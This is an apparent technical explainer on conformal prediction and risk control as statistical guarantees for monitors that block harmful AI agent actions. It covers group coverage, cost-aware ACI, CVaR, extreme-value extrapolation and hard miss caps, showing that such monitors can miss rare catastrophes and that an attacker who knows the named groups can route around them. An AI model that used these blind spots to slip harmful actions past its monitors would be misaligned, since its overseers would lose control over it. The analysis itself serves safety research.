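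### Why no useful method covers every input

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proved that only nearly useless methods can meet this requirement. The proof adapts a lemma by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, who published their own version of the result in 2014. The result applies when the cases are independent draws from one source and the same input never occurs twice. If the answer is a number, the prediction set must have infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. If the answer is one of several labels, each label must be in the set with probability at least 1 − α.

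A monitor with α = 0.1% would then include "harmful" in its prediction set at least 99.9% of the time. If it blocked every action whose set included that label, it would block at least 99.9% of actions, even if the agent never did anything harmful.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that for inputs in some region, a method returns an interval no longer than 100 with a probability somewhat above α. We can shrink the region until it contains only one case in a billion. A sample of a million cases then has a 99.9% chance of containing none from the region.

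A second source can be identical outside the region but have outcomes inside it scattered over a range of many millions. Samples from the two sources almost always look the same, so the method still returns its short intervals. With the second source, those intervals nearly always miss, so the miss rate in the region exceeds α. This contradicts the assumption that the method works for every source, so no such method exists. For labels, the same argument uses a second source in which the true label is one the method omits.

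A method can satisfy the requirement by ignoring the data and returning the full set with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. This is a random version of the blind schedule that achieves perfect long-run coverage. Vovk uses it to show that the 1 − α in the theorem cannot be higher.

The result does not apply when an input has a positive probability of recurring, because a method can then calibrate on that input's earlier occurrences alone. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the theory, adds a second exception for cases where the true distribution is known. Neither exception helps much with AI agents. Whether deleting a folder is harmful depends on what it contains and what the user asked for, and that context rarely repeats, even if an agent runs the same command thousands of times. The theorem also does not rule out conditional coverage that holds only in the limit of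 unlimited data, which is achievable if similar inputs have similar outcomes.

Marginal coverage also averages over calibration sets, but with split conformal prediction, a large calibration set makes a badly wrong threshold unlikely. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2023) shows that full conformal prediction, which uses all the data both to fit the model and to set the threshold, lacks this protection. With some learning algorithms, a fraction of nearly α of large training sets lead to prediction sets that almost always miss the true value.

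### Every group above a minimum size

Barber and colleagues studied a weaker requirement that ignores very small groups. The miss rate must be at most α in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of all cases. If α = 5% and δ = 10%, a doctor's forecasts must be right for at least 95% of patients in any group that includes at least a tenth of the population. Any set of inputs counts as a group, so nobody has to list the groups in advance.

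Marginal coverage is enough to achieve this if the target miss rate is αδ instead of α. For any group with a frequency of at least δ,

αδ ≥ P(miss) ≥ P(miss and in group) = P(in group) × P(miss | in group) ≥ δ × P(miss | in group).

Dividing by δ shows that the miss rate in the group is at most α. The doctor would need marginal coverage of 99.5%.

Barber and colleagues then prove that no method does essentially better. Let L(q) be the smallest average width at which a method that knew the true distribution could achieve marginal coverage of q. If inputs never repeat, any method that covers all groups of frequency δ has an average width of at least

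the minimum, over c between 0 and 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ).

The number c accounts for a way to reduce the average width slightly. A method can aim for an even lower miss rate, cαδ, and use the remaining allowed misses to return an empty set some of the time. This reduces the width by at most a share α, because L(1 − cαδ) is never smaller than L(1 − αδ) and the fraction in front is never below 1 − α. If α is 10%, the average width is at least 90% of what the all-knowing method would need for marginal coverage of 1 − αδ.

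In the running example, the ten catastrophic actions have a frequency of 0.001%. To miss at most 10% of them, an operator needs a target of 10% × 0.001%, or one in a million. At this target, split conformal prediction always returns the full set unless it has at least 999,999 calibration cases. With exactly that many, the threshold is the highest score among them, so a single odd case can determine it.

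Even then, the guarantee allows an average of one catastrophe per million actions. Lowering that average to 0.01 would require a target of one in 100 million and at least 99,999,999 calibration cases.

One strength of the lemma is that it covers groups nobody has thought of, as long as new actions are exchangeable with the old ones.

### Groups named in advance

The operator can get much better results by listing the groups beforehand. Vovk's method sorts the calibration cases into categories and computes a separate threshold for each. If the data are exchangeable, the probability of a miss is at most α within every category.

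The categories can depend on the true answer, because the method tests each candidate answer against past cases that had that answer. Vovk tried this on a spam filter with a target miss rate of 5%. Averaged over eight random splits of the data, a single threshold missed 3.6% of legitimate emails and 9.1% of spam. With separate thresholds for legitimate emails and spam, both rates were about 5%.

A monitor could use "catastrophic" as one of these categories. A 10% target then requires only nine labelled catastrophes, and the threshold is the lowest of their nine danger scores. A new catastrophe doesn't have to be labelled, but it must be exchangeable with the nine. Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100 cases.

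Vovk's categories cannot overlap, but real groups often do. One action might be a database command, run at night, for a new customer. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, developed a method for any finite list of groups that one can identify from the input. For k groups and n calibration cases, it guarantees for every group that

1 − α ≤ coverage in the group ≤ 1 − α + k/((n + 1) × frequency of the group).

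The lower limit is the safety guarantee, and the upper limit keeps the sets from being needlessly wide. With 20 groups, 999,999 calibration cases and a group frequency of 0.001%, the last term is 2, or 200 percentage points. This makes the upper limit meaningless, so the method could return the full set for every member of the group.

The same method can protect against changes in the mix of inputs. The user specifies a family of possible changes, and if a finite number of parameters describes that family, Gibbs and colleagues guarantee coverage for every change in it. For richer families, their method can only estimate the coverage it achieves.

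A user can specify a family of groups, such as all sets of patients who resemble a given patient, instead of listing each group. For each new case, Barber and colleagues use the highest threshold among the sufficiently common groups in the family that include that case. How well this works depends on the family's VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its groups can divide in every possible way. For balls in d-dimensional space, the VC dimension is d + 1.

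With n data points, no method for exchangeable data can improve on the αδ solution if almost every set of 2n + 2 points can be divided up in this way. If the VC dimension is far below δn/log²(n), the method's intervals are close to the narrowest that the underlying model allows. For groups as rare as the catastrophic actions, even a VC dimension of 1 would require about 30 million calibration cases, ignoring constant factors.

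Macro-coverage is a compromise for data with many rare classes. It averages the coverage rates of all classes with equal weight, and some methods guarantee it with a finite amount of data. Rare classes count for more than they do in marginal coverage, but a method can still fail completely on one of them. If an operator sorts actions into 20 classes, a method that covers 19 perfectly and never covers the last has macro-coverage of 95%.

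Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, focus on the root mean square of the miss rate across inputs, which gives high miss rates extra weight. If one could hold this figure at 0.1%, a group making up 0.001% of inputs could have a miss rate of at most 32%, whereas a 0.1% limit on the ordinary average would allow 100%. Exact control for each input is impossible, so their method applies to averages over similar inputs. Misses on a few catastrophic actions could barely change such an average if many harmless actions look like them.

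Groups can also depend on what the system decides. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate guarantee for each decision a system can take, so that a doctor's safe decisions cannot compensate for risky surgery. Changing the prediction sets changes the decisions, so these groups are not fixed in advance. For a monitor, this would prevent correct blocks from offsetting harmful approvals. But if the monitor approves nearly a million actions with a miss rate of 0.1%, the nearly 1,000 misses could still include all ten catastrophic actions.

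### Groups in an adversarial stream

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, or from a known variation of it. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) dropped this assumption in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. Their algorithm, MVP, works with overlapping groups that the user names in advance. In each round, it checks which groups the new case belongs to and how often each candidate threshold has missed in those groups. It then finds two neighbouring thresholds, one that has missed too often and one that has missed too rarely, and picks between them at random, much like Foster and Hart's procedure for calibrated forecasts.

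The result is multivalid coverage, which means that the realised coverage approaches the target for every combination of a group and a narrow range of thresholds. If a combination has occurred n times, its expected error is of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the number of groups and thresholds. Because the guarantee applies to each range of thresholds separately, a method cannot satisfy it by alternating full and empty sets. The adversary may react to everything that has happened, but may not concentrate the scores on a single value. Adding a little random noise to the scores ensures this.

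Bastani and colleagues compared MVP with ACI on 20 years of stock returns. They disturbed the returns by different amounts on every second trading day, every third, and so on up to every twentieth. MVP had the correct coverage in all of these overlapping groups of days, but ACI did not. They then presented the cases in order of their scores, so that each case was harder than the last. ACI met its overall target by returning the full range on most days, while MVP's intervals widened in step with the scores.

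The guarantee is too weak to be useful when there are only ten catastrophic actions. With n = 10, the theorem's error term is at least 52 percentage points before it is multiplied by a constant that grows with the number of groups and thresholds. Much of this error is unavoidable, because the coverage of ten cases varies widely by chance alone.

Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, extended ACI to several groups. Each group has its own number, and the threshold for a case is the sum of the numbers for all its groups. After each round, the method adjusts those numbers as ACI would. Over T rounds, the number of misses in any group can differ from its target by an amount of order √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds. In tests, the method approached its target faster than MVP and the differences stayed much smaller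 than the bound, but Ramalingam and colleagues could not prove that this always happens.

An operator might instead run a separate copy of ACI on the catastrophic actions alone. With a step size of 0.005, ACI's general bound allows the number of misses to differ from its target by about 200, so it is uninformative for a group of ten. The method could in fact miss all ten without ever returning the full set. With a 10% target, the working level starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.0045 with each miss, so it is still 0.055 after ten misses in a row.

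With the target and starting level both set to 0.1%, the copy could miss only one of the ten catastrophic actions, because after the first miss it would block the next 799. But a separate copy works only if the monitor can recognise a catastrophic action when it arrives, and in that case the monitor should block it.

### Short windows

Coverage can also be uneven over time. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) derives a bound on how far coverage can fall short within a window, and notes that the bound may be uninformative for windows of fixed length. Protection over short periods therefore requires a method designed to provide it.

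Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, run several copies of ACI with different step sizes and give more weight to those that have done well recently. Their theorem compares the method's working level with the ideal level, at which the next set would have exactly the right chance of a miss. For a window of w rounds, the average squared gap between the two levels is of order

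√(log w / w) + √(shift / w),

where "shift" is the total distance that the ideal level moves during the window. Turning this into a statement about coverage requires some further assumptions about the distribution of the scores.

The method works much better in practice than the theorem guarantees. In simulations, it tracked both gradual drift and sudden jumps, whereas MVP did well only when nothing changed. But with a target miss rate of 10% and an ideal level that never moves, the theorem's constants give a limit above 100 percentage points on the typical gap in a 500-round window. Lowering that limit to 5 points would take a window of roughly 170 million rounds. One reason is that the theorem requires at least one copy to have a step size above 1, while the largest in the experiments was 0.128.

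*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* gives a guarantee for windows of every length at once. In any window of k rounds, the method's regret compared with the best fixed threshold is of order √k, so the average regret per round is of order 1/√k, which is small only in long windows. For a single round, the bound is of order 1, as large as the loss can be.

No limit on an average could give a stronger guarantee for a single round, where the actual miss rate is either 0% or 100%. Even a guarantee that the miss rate never exceeds 0.1% in any window of 1,000 actions allows one miss per window. If the ten catastrophic actions fall in ten different windows, all ten could be missed without violating the guarantee.

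### Image classifiers that fail on whole classes

An audit of image classifiers shows how far coverage for individual groups can fall below a respectable average. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three families of models that classify images by matching them to text. They calibrated prediction sets on photographs from 1,000 classes, with a coverage target of 90%, then applied them to about 50 sketches per class.

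Overall coverage on the sketches was about 86% for all three families. But in each family, 10% to 12% of classes had coverage below 70%, and in the worst classes the prediction sets never contained the right answer. With 50 images per class, almost no class would fall below 70% by chance if its true coverage were 90%.

Average coverage looked acceptable because the models classified many sketches correctly. The prediction set contained the true class 97–99% of the time when a model's first choice was right, but only 65–75% of the time when it was wrong. In some classes, nearly all the first choices were wrong. Larger models were more accurate, but the share of classes with coverage below 70% hardly changed.

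Sharma and Dutta also tried several repairs. The table shows their results for CLIP.

| Method | Overall coverage | Coverage of the worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold from photographs | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 classes |
| A threshold for each class from photographs | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 classes |
| Conf-OT, which adjusts the scores using unlabelled sketches | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 classes |
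| A threshold for each class from labelled sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 classes |

Conf-OT brought overall coverage almost back to its target but did not improve coverage of the worst class. Only labelled sketches did, and many were needed. With 15 labels per class, or 15,000 in total, coverage of the worst class reached about 53%. With five or fewer per class, the method had to return sets containing every class.

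Raising the overall target to 99.9% was not enough either. Coverage of the worst class rose only to 31%, although the average set contained 453 of the 1,000 classes. At that target, Barber and colleagues' lemma would not guarantee any coverage for an individual class, even without the change from photographs to sketches. Each class makes up about 0.1% of the images, so the sets could miss one class every time without pushing the overall miss rate above 0.1%.

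The change from photographs to sketches breaks exchangeability, so the audit doesn't contradict any theorem about marginal coverage. Sharma and Dutta also could not fully separate the effects of poor calibration from those of poor classification, and they measured coverage, not harm. But coverage of the worst class was also low on new photographs, where exchangeability held. It was only about 20% with a single threshold. Separate thresholds raised it to 52–55%, which is within the range that chance would explain for so few images per class.

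### Dangers that nobody has named

The main defence of group guarantees is that operators already know many of the dangerous groups, such as actions that move money, delete data without a backup or change access rights. A group defined by what its actions can do may also include failures whose causes nobody foresaw.

Suppose that a million actions include roughly 8,000 irreversible ones, that all ten catastrophic actions are among them, and that the monitor can recognise irreversible actions. About 1 in 800 irreversible actions is then catastrophic, so the αδ lemma requires far fewer calibration cases. The table shows the minimum number of cases needed for a finite threshold.

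| Cases used for calibration | To miss at most 10% of catastrophic actions | To miss at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 999,999 | 9,999,999 |
| Irreversible actions only | 7,999 | 79,999 |
| Catastrophic actions only | 9 | 99 |

Naming the group reduces labelling by a factor of more than 100, but the data must still contain just as many catastrophes. Each sample in the middle column contains about ten on average, and each sample in the last column about 100. An operator could stage catastrophes in a test environment, but the guarantee would carry over to real catastrophes only if they had similar danger scores.

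An operator can also require human approval for all 8,000 irreversible actions, which needs no statistics. Reviewers can then block any of these actions that they recognise as catastrophic, including kinds that have never happened before. This does not protect against a catastrophe caused by actions outside the group, such as a series of steps that are each reversible. An attacker who knows which groups the operator has named will look for such a route.

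Statistical guarantees are weakest for failures that nobody has named. A new kind of failure is like the tiny region in Vovk's proof, where the calibration data contain no cases and any outcome is possible. The αδ lemma can cover such failures only if they were already occurring at the same rate when the operator collected the calibration data. A new attack or model version breaks that condition.

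Naming every group is not enough either. In Sharma and Dutta's audit, all 1,000 classes had names, but nothing the researchers measured on photographs predicted well which classes would fail on sketches (correlations were between 0.06 and 0.19). *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that if the data can change in any way, no method can find the right threshold for every class without labels from the new conditions.

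*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses some labelled data to train a second model that predicts where an existing classifier will be wrong, then adjusts the prediction sets based on those predictions. In experiments, this substantially improved coverage for difficult cases, though the method guarantees only marginal coverage. Because the second model learns from labelled errors, it has little information about kinds of catastrophe that have not yet happened.

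## Weighting misses by harm and capping their number

Under group guarantees, a leaked customer database still counts as one miss, the same as an unwanted email. An operator could limit average harm instead. Or the operator could keep counting misses but require the count to stay within its allowance at all times, so that a good record later cannot make up for a bad start.

### A limit on average harm

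Conformal risk control extends split conformal prediction from misses to losses of different sizes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, assume that the loss in each case has a known maximum, B, and that a single setting makes the system more or less cautious. More caution must never increase the loss. The operator works out the loss that each of n calibration cases would have caused at each setting, then picks the least cautious setting for which

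(total loss on the calibration cases + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is now the average loss that the operator tolerates. If no setting qualifies, the system uses the most cautious one, whose loss must never exceed α. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, its expected loss is then at most α. Feng and colleagues' phone monitor follows this rule with B = 1, which is why it adds one to its count of harmful actions.

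If the operator could also see the loss of the new case, they could choose the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. Each of these cases is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected loss of the new case would be at most α. The operator doesn't know the new loss, but it cannot exceed B, so the rule uses B in its place. The resulting setting is at least as cautious, and more caution cannot raise the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

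A large B requires a lot of data. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000,000 units and the operator tolerates an average loss of 1 unit per action. Even if the calibration cases contain no loss, B/(n + 1) must be at most 1, so the operator needs at least 999,999 cases. With exactly that many, a single unit of loss in the data rules out a setting. With 1,999,999 cases, the data may contain one catastrophe.

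Weighting by harm therefore does not reduce the amount of data needed. Dividing every loss by a million puts the losses on a scale from 0 to 1 and makes the target one in a million. Meeting that target takes 999,999 cases, the same number the αδ lemma required to keep the miss rate on ten catastrophic actions below 10%.

In return, the operator gets a limit on the chance of a catastrophe. If the expected loss per action is at most 1 unit and a catastrophe counts as a loss of one million units, the chance that the next action causes one is at most one in a million. That still allows an average of one catastrophe over a million actions. The limit also does not apply to an attacker whose actions differ from those in the calibration data.

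The guarantee also depends on a correct value of B. If the worst catastrophe turns out to cause a loss of 10 million units, the same 999,999 cases guarantee an average loss of at most 10 units instead of 1. For losses without a maximum, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest a transformation such as the inverse tangent, which maps them to a bounded range. But this turns a loss of 1 unit into 0.79 and a loss of a million into 1.57, so a catastrophe would count only twice as much as a trivial harm.

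The assumption that more caution never increases the loss can also fail. Blocking an agent halfway through moving a database might do more damage than letting it finish. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this assumption, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. Replacing each loss with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one restores the guarantee, but the system may then have to be very conservative.

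Their experiments used losses between 0 and 1. In one, the loss was the share of polyp pixels that a model missed in a medical image. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%. A loss that is usually zero and occasionally a million is much harder to calibrate.

Lowering B, the maximum possible loss, can help more than collecting more data. If an agent's permissions prevent it from destroying more than 1,000 units of value, 999 calibration cases are enough for an average loss of 1 unit. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) starts from a version of the rule that uses a smaller maximum for cautious settings when the operator knows one.

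They then improve the rule by using the part of the allowed loss that it leaves unused. In an image-classification test with 50 calibration cases and a target of 15%, this raised the average loss from 14.21% to 14.95% and shrank the average prediction set from 10.77 labels to 8.92. Smaller sets give more specific answers, which is useful in classification, but a monitor improved in this way would let more harm through while staying within the limit.

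### Making ACI respond to severity

Conformal risk control needs exchangeable data, whereas ACI works on any sequence but lowers its level by the same amount after every miss. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". They warn that a machine under ACI's control could get into serious trouble faster than the method adapts. Their version sets

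α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t) × (1 + βc(t))),

where c(t) is the cost of any safety violation in round t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β determines how much that cost matters. With β = 0, this is ordinary ACI.

Wu and colleagues use the rule to keep a machine inside a safe region. A model predicts the safety margin after each possible action, and the controller considers only actions whose predicted margin is at least the current allowance for prediction error. The machine can therefore leave the safe region only if the prediction error exceeds the allowance, which counts as a miss. A telescoping sum shows that the long-run average of err × (1 + βc) equals α, where err is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and c is the harm in that round. Violations therefore occur in at most a fraction α of rounds, and the average harm they cause per round is at most α/β. The proof requires a known maximum harm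 and a recovery action that is always available, such as emergency braking.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control problems in which leaving the safe region improved task performance. The table shows some of their results for MountainCar, a standard problem in which a car has to climb a hill. The cost per violation is the average cost divided by the violation rate.

| Method and target | Steps in violation | Average cost per step | Cost per violation | Task score (lower is better) |
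|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI, 10% | 5.98% | 0.00376 | 0.063 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware ACI, 10% | 1.53% | 0.00079 | 0.052 | −1.91 |
| ACI, 1% | 0.89% | 0.00023 | 0.026 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware ACI, 1% | 0.30% | 0.00007 | 0.023 | −1.88 |

With a 10% target, the cost-aware version reduced the average cost by 79%, mostly by having fewer violations. The cost per violation fell by only 18%. Comparing the methods at the same target also favours the cost-aware version, because weighted misses use up its allowance faster and make it more conservative overall. Ordinary ACI with a 1% target beat cost-aware ACI with a 10% target on every measure in the table, so on this problem an operator could have done better by lowering the target than by weighting the misses.

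The theoretical benefit is clearer when the weights are very large. The running example has a target of 0.1%, γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.001. If a catastrophe has a harm of 1 and β = 999, each missed catastrophe counts as 1,000 misses. The weighted total cannot exceed about 2,000, so at most two of the ten catastrophic actions can get through.

A catastrophe lowers the level by about 5, and each success raises it by only 0.000005, so if the first catastrophe comes early, the monitor blocks almost everything for the next million actions. The weights give strong protection against a second catastrophe but none against the first, because the monitor adjusts only to harm that has already happened.

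### The average of the worst cases

An overall average can look good simply because most actions do no harm. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a common measure in finance, instead averages losses over only a chosen worst share of cases, such as the worst 10%.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses CVaR to limit toxic output. A language model writes several answers to each prompt, and a classifier scores their toxicity. The system may use only answers that score below a threshold, and it declines to respond if there are none. People rate the answers to a sample of prompts, and the loss for each prompt is the worst rating among the answers that a given threshold allows. The method picks the loosest threshold that keeps an upper confidence limit on CVaR within the target.

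The guarantee holds even if the classifier disagrees with the human raters, though the system may then have to generate more answers before it finds an acceptable one. It assumes that ratings have a maximum and that future prompts come from the same source as the sample. It is exact only in the limit of a very large sample.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts with the model LLaMA 2 7B, using a second toxicity classifier in place of human raters. The method kept the average toxicity of the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of cases within the targets. The worst 10% of the 4,000 test prompts is 400 prompts, which is enough to measure an average, but the worst 0.001%, the share of catastrophic actions in the running example, would be only 0.04 prompts.

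Averaging losses over a wide tail obscures catastrophes almost as much as averaging over all actions. Suppose a catastrophe has a loss of 1, other harms count as 0, and all ten catastrophic actions get through. The worst 10% of the million actions contains 100,000 actions, with an average loss of only 0.0001. The worst 0.001% contains only the ten catastrophic actions, with an average loss of 1. A single catastrophe would give this smaller group an average loss of 0.1, so any limit below 0.1 would rule out even one.

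*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control to CVaR, the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst cases, for exchangeable data if more caution never increases the loss. It also accounts for this limit while training the model, which improved performance compared with adjusting a finished model. But controlling the average over a very small fraction of cases still takes a lot of data. The average over the worst 0.001% is at most 100,000 times the overall average, so an operator could keep it below 0.1 by keeping the overall average below one in a million. With the original rule, that again takes at least 999,999 cases.

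Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop the assumption that the data come from one source. They use the fact that CVaR is the smallest value, over all choices of a cutoff c, of

c + (average of max(loss − c, 0))/(share of cases in the tail).

For a fixed cutoff c, this is an ordinary average, which a controller like that of Lekeufack and colleagues can limit. A second procedure learns a good cutoff while the controller runs. For any sequence of bounded losses, the realised CVaR exceeds its target by at most a constant divided by √T.

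The constant grows roughly with the inverse square of the fraction of cases in the tail. For losses between 0 and 1 and a million rounds, the main term of the bound is about 0.03 for the worst 10% of cases. For the worst 1% it is about 2.5, which exceeds the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing. For the worst 0.001% it is about 2.5 million.

### Extrapolating beyond the data

An operator who cannot collect a million cases could assume that the tail of the data has a particular shape. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) do this for prediction intervals in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods. Split conformal prediction gives an infinite threshold when the target miss rate is too small for the calibration set. They replace that threshold with an estimate that can exceed every observed score.

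Under mild conditions, the scores above a high cutoff u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This distribution has a scale, σ, and a shape, ξ, which is positive for heavy tails and negative for tails with a finite end. If a share p of scores lie above u, the score that new cases exceed with probability α is approximately

u + (σ/ξ) × ((p/α)^ξ − 1).

With 10,000 calibration scores, a tail defined by the top 100, and a target of one in a million, the ratio p/α is 10,000. The threshold lies 9σ above u if ξ is close to 0, 15σ if ξ is 0.1, and 27σ if ξ is 0.2. A hundred scores determine ξ only to within about 0.1, so the data could not reliably distinguish these cases.

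To allow for this uncertainty, Pasche and colleagues use the upper end of a confidence interval for the threshold. They prove that the prediction interval has the right coverage if the confidence interval does. For a target error rate of one in a million, they could allow half of the error probability for the confidence interval and half for the new case. The confidence interval could then be wrong in at most one in two million samples. The standard methods for calculating such intervals are approximate, and it would be hard to check that one is this accurate.

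Pasche and colleagues applied the method to one-day forecasts of river flow. Ordinary conformal intervals were either infinite or missed too often, while theirs were finite and had better coverage. Extrapolating from large floods to extreme ones is plausible because the same river and weather produce both. But an agent's catastrophic action may have a cause that its minor errors lack, such as a stolen password, and an attacker can create cases that do not fit the assumed tail.

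### A cap on misses at every moment

The second approach still counts misses but makes the limit strict. In *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, Liu (2026) requires the number of misses after t rounds to be at most αt, for every t and every sequence of data. Liu's example is an inspection team that must immediately correct each fault missing from its list, but has the resources for only one correction per ten parts. Unused corrections carry over, but the team cannot use future ones early. A method with a good long-run average could miss a fault before the team had a correction available.

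The cap forces the method to start with full sets. Before round 1/α, αt is less than one, so no miss is allowed, and any answer left out of a set could turn out to be the true one. The first nine sets must therefore be full if the target is 10%, and the first 999,999 if it is one in a million. With the one-in-a-million target, the method may then miss in the millionth round.

For a monitor, this means blocking 999,999 actions before it may let through one harmful action, which could be a catastrophe. At the running example's target of 0.1%, the monitor has to block only the first 999. By action 10,000, the cap allows ten misses, enough for the monitor to miss all ten catastrophic actions.

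The cap also doesn't prevent bursts of misses. If the monitor lets through no harmful actions in the first 900,000 actions, it can then let through 900 in a row without exceeding the cap. Liu notes that the cap does not guarantee coverage in short windows or for particular kinds of cases.

An operator can add the cap to any existing method with what Liu calls a quota guard, which returns the full set whenever another miss would break the limit. He tested it on predictions of California house prices, with a target of 10% and 5,160 predictions per run. Ordinary ACI finished with a miss rate of 10.00% but exceeded the cap at some point in every run, by up to 12 misses. The guard prevented all these violations and made the intervals 2.9% longer on average with one prediction model and 4.1% longer with another. These increases are small, but at a target of one in a million, every interval in the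 experiment would have had to cover the full range of prices.

The guard needs feedback on each miss before the next decision. If feedback can be up to d rounds late, Liu runs d + 1 copies of a method in turn, each with its own cap. Each copy must start with its own series of full sets, so with a target of 0.1% and a delay of 100 actions, a monitor would have to block the first 100,899 actions. If harm took eight weeks to discover, as in the Medicare case, the running example would need about 154,000 copies. Each would handle at most seven actions, so the monitor would block all one million.

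An operator could also cap harm directly. Suppose the allowance grows by 1 unit per action, and the monitor runs an action only if the most harm it could do fits within the unused allowance. A catastrophic action that could do a million units of harm would have to wait for at least a million actions, and it could never run if the operator always kept the unused allowance below a million. This guarantee holds for any sequence of actions, but only if the operator has a reliable upper limit on the harm each action could do. With those limits, the monitor could simply block every action that might be catastrophic.

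### Why the cap is costly even with perfect knowledge

Besides returning full sets at the start, a method has to return larger sets than necessary in some other rounds to stay under the cap. Even if it knew the distribution of the data and always returned the smallest sets that miss with probability α, its number of misses would still vary by chance, as with Gui and colleagues' oracle, and could exceed the cap.

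Liu measures a method's excess size as the total size of its sets minus the total expected for the best method without a cap. He proves that, for independent data from one source and under some conditions on how set size varies with the miss rate, the lowest achievable excess depends on when one measures it.

| What is measured | Growth over T rounds | Effect of 1,000 times as many rounds |
|---|---|---|
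| Expected extra size at a final round known in advance | log T | adds a fixed amount |
| Largest expected extra size at any round up to T | T^(1/3) | 10 times as much |
| Average over runs of the largest extra size reached in each run | √T | 32 times as much |

The middle rate comes from a trade-off. A method can keep some unused misses in reserve for a run of bad luck, but each unused miss means the method's sets have been larger than necessary, so a reserve of up to L misses adds a loss of order L. The method must also adjust its miss probability to keep the reserve between 0 and L. A larger reserve allows gentler adjustments, which add a loss of order 1/L² per round, or T/L² in total. The two losses balance when L is of order T^(1/3).

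If the method knows when the stream will end, it can use up its reserve by then and finish with a cost of only order log T. But Liu shows that the expected cost of such a method must reach at least order √(T/log T) at some earlier round. The √T in the last row is based on the highest cost reached in each run, so it also includes chance variation in the sizes of the sets.

Liu's methods achieve all three rates without knowing the distribution, and estimating thresholds from past scores adds a cost of at most order log T. The cap also has a lower cost than Gui and colleagues' tightest two-sided limit, whose cost grows in proportion to T, although Gui and colleagues measured cost differently.

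These rates describe what happens as a stream grows while α stays fixed. They are little help at a target of one in a million, because the main drawback for any deployment of about a million steps is that the first 999,999 sets are full.

### Two ways to allow almost no misses

An operator could try to avoid this trade-off by setting the target α to 0. If ACI's starting level α(1) is also 0, a success leaves the level unchanged, since the update adds γ × 0. At level 0, the threshold can equal the highest calibration score, so the set may leave out some answers and a miss is possible. One miss lowers the level to −γ. ACI then returns the full set forever, because full sets always succeed and successes don't raise the level. It therefore misses at most once on any sequence. If the method returns the full set at level 0, as in Liu's version of ACI, it never misses but is also never informative.

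For a monitor, this amounts to a rule to shut down the agent permanently after the first harmful action gets through. The rule prevents a catastrophe only if that first action is a lesser harm. Suppose that, without the rule, 1,000 harmful actions out of a million would get through in random order, ten of them catastrophic. The first would have only a 1% chance of being catastrophic, so the rule would usually stop the agent after a lesser harm, but it would do so after only about 1,000 actions on average. If the monitor would miss only the ten catastrophic actions, the first miss would be a catastrophe. An attacker could also make sure that the most harmful action is the first to get through.

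Overman and Bayati's controller could rule out a first loss by starting one step above full caution, where the agent can take only the fallback action. The similar controller of Lekeufack and colleagues can start lower if changes in λ take effect immediately. It can start one step above λ_safe, the caution level at which the agent stops doing harm, and its total loss after t steps is then at most αt, the same cap Liu requires.

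If an agent can do no harm while it is allowed only to read public files, for example, it can do useful work from the start. But after about 1/α actions without a loss, λ falls below the safe level, and the protection against a first catastrophe ends. With α = 0, the controller never lowers λ, so the agent stays at the safe level permanently, and a fixed restriction would give the same protection.

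The designer must therefore know which level is safe before the agent starts. Suppose the designer believes λ_safe is 0.5 and starts the controller at 0.51 with a step size of 0.01, but the true safe level is 0.8. Even with α = 0, the bound allows 30 losses, and any of them could be a catastrophe.

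## Estimating very small failure rates directly

Before relying on a monitor to stop catastrophic actions, a developer can also measure how often the agent takes them. In the running example, ten in a million actions are catastrophic. If the developer tested the agent on a million similar actions in a sandbox, where it can do no real damage, the chance of seeing no catastrophic action would be about 0.005%. With 100,000 test actions, the chance would be 37%. Testing can therefore expose a danger of this size, but confirming that a rate is low enough to accept takes far more tests.

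### The rule of three

Suppose that each test fails independently with probability p. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

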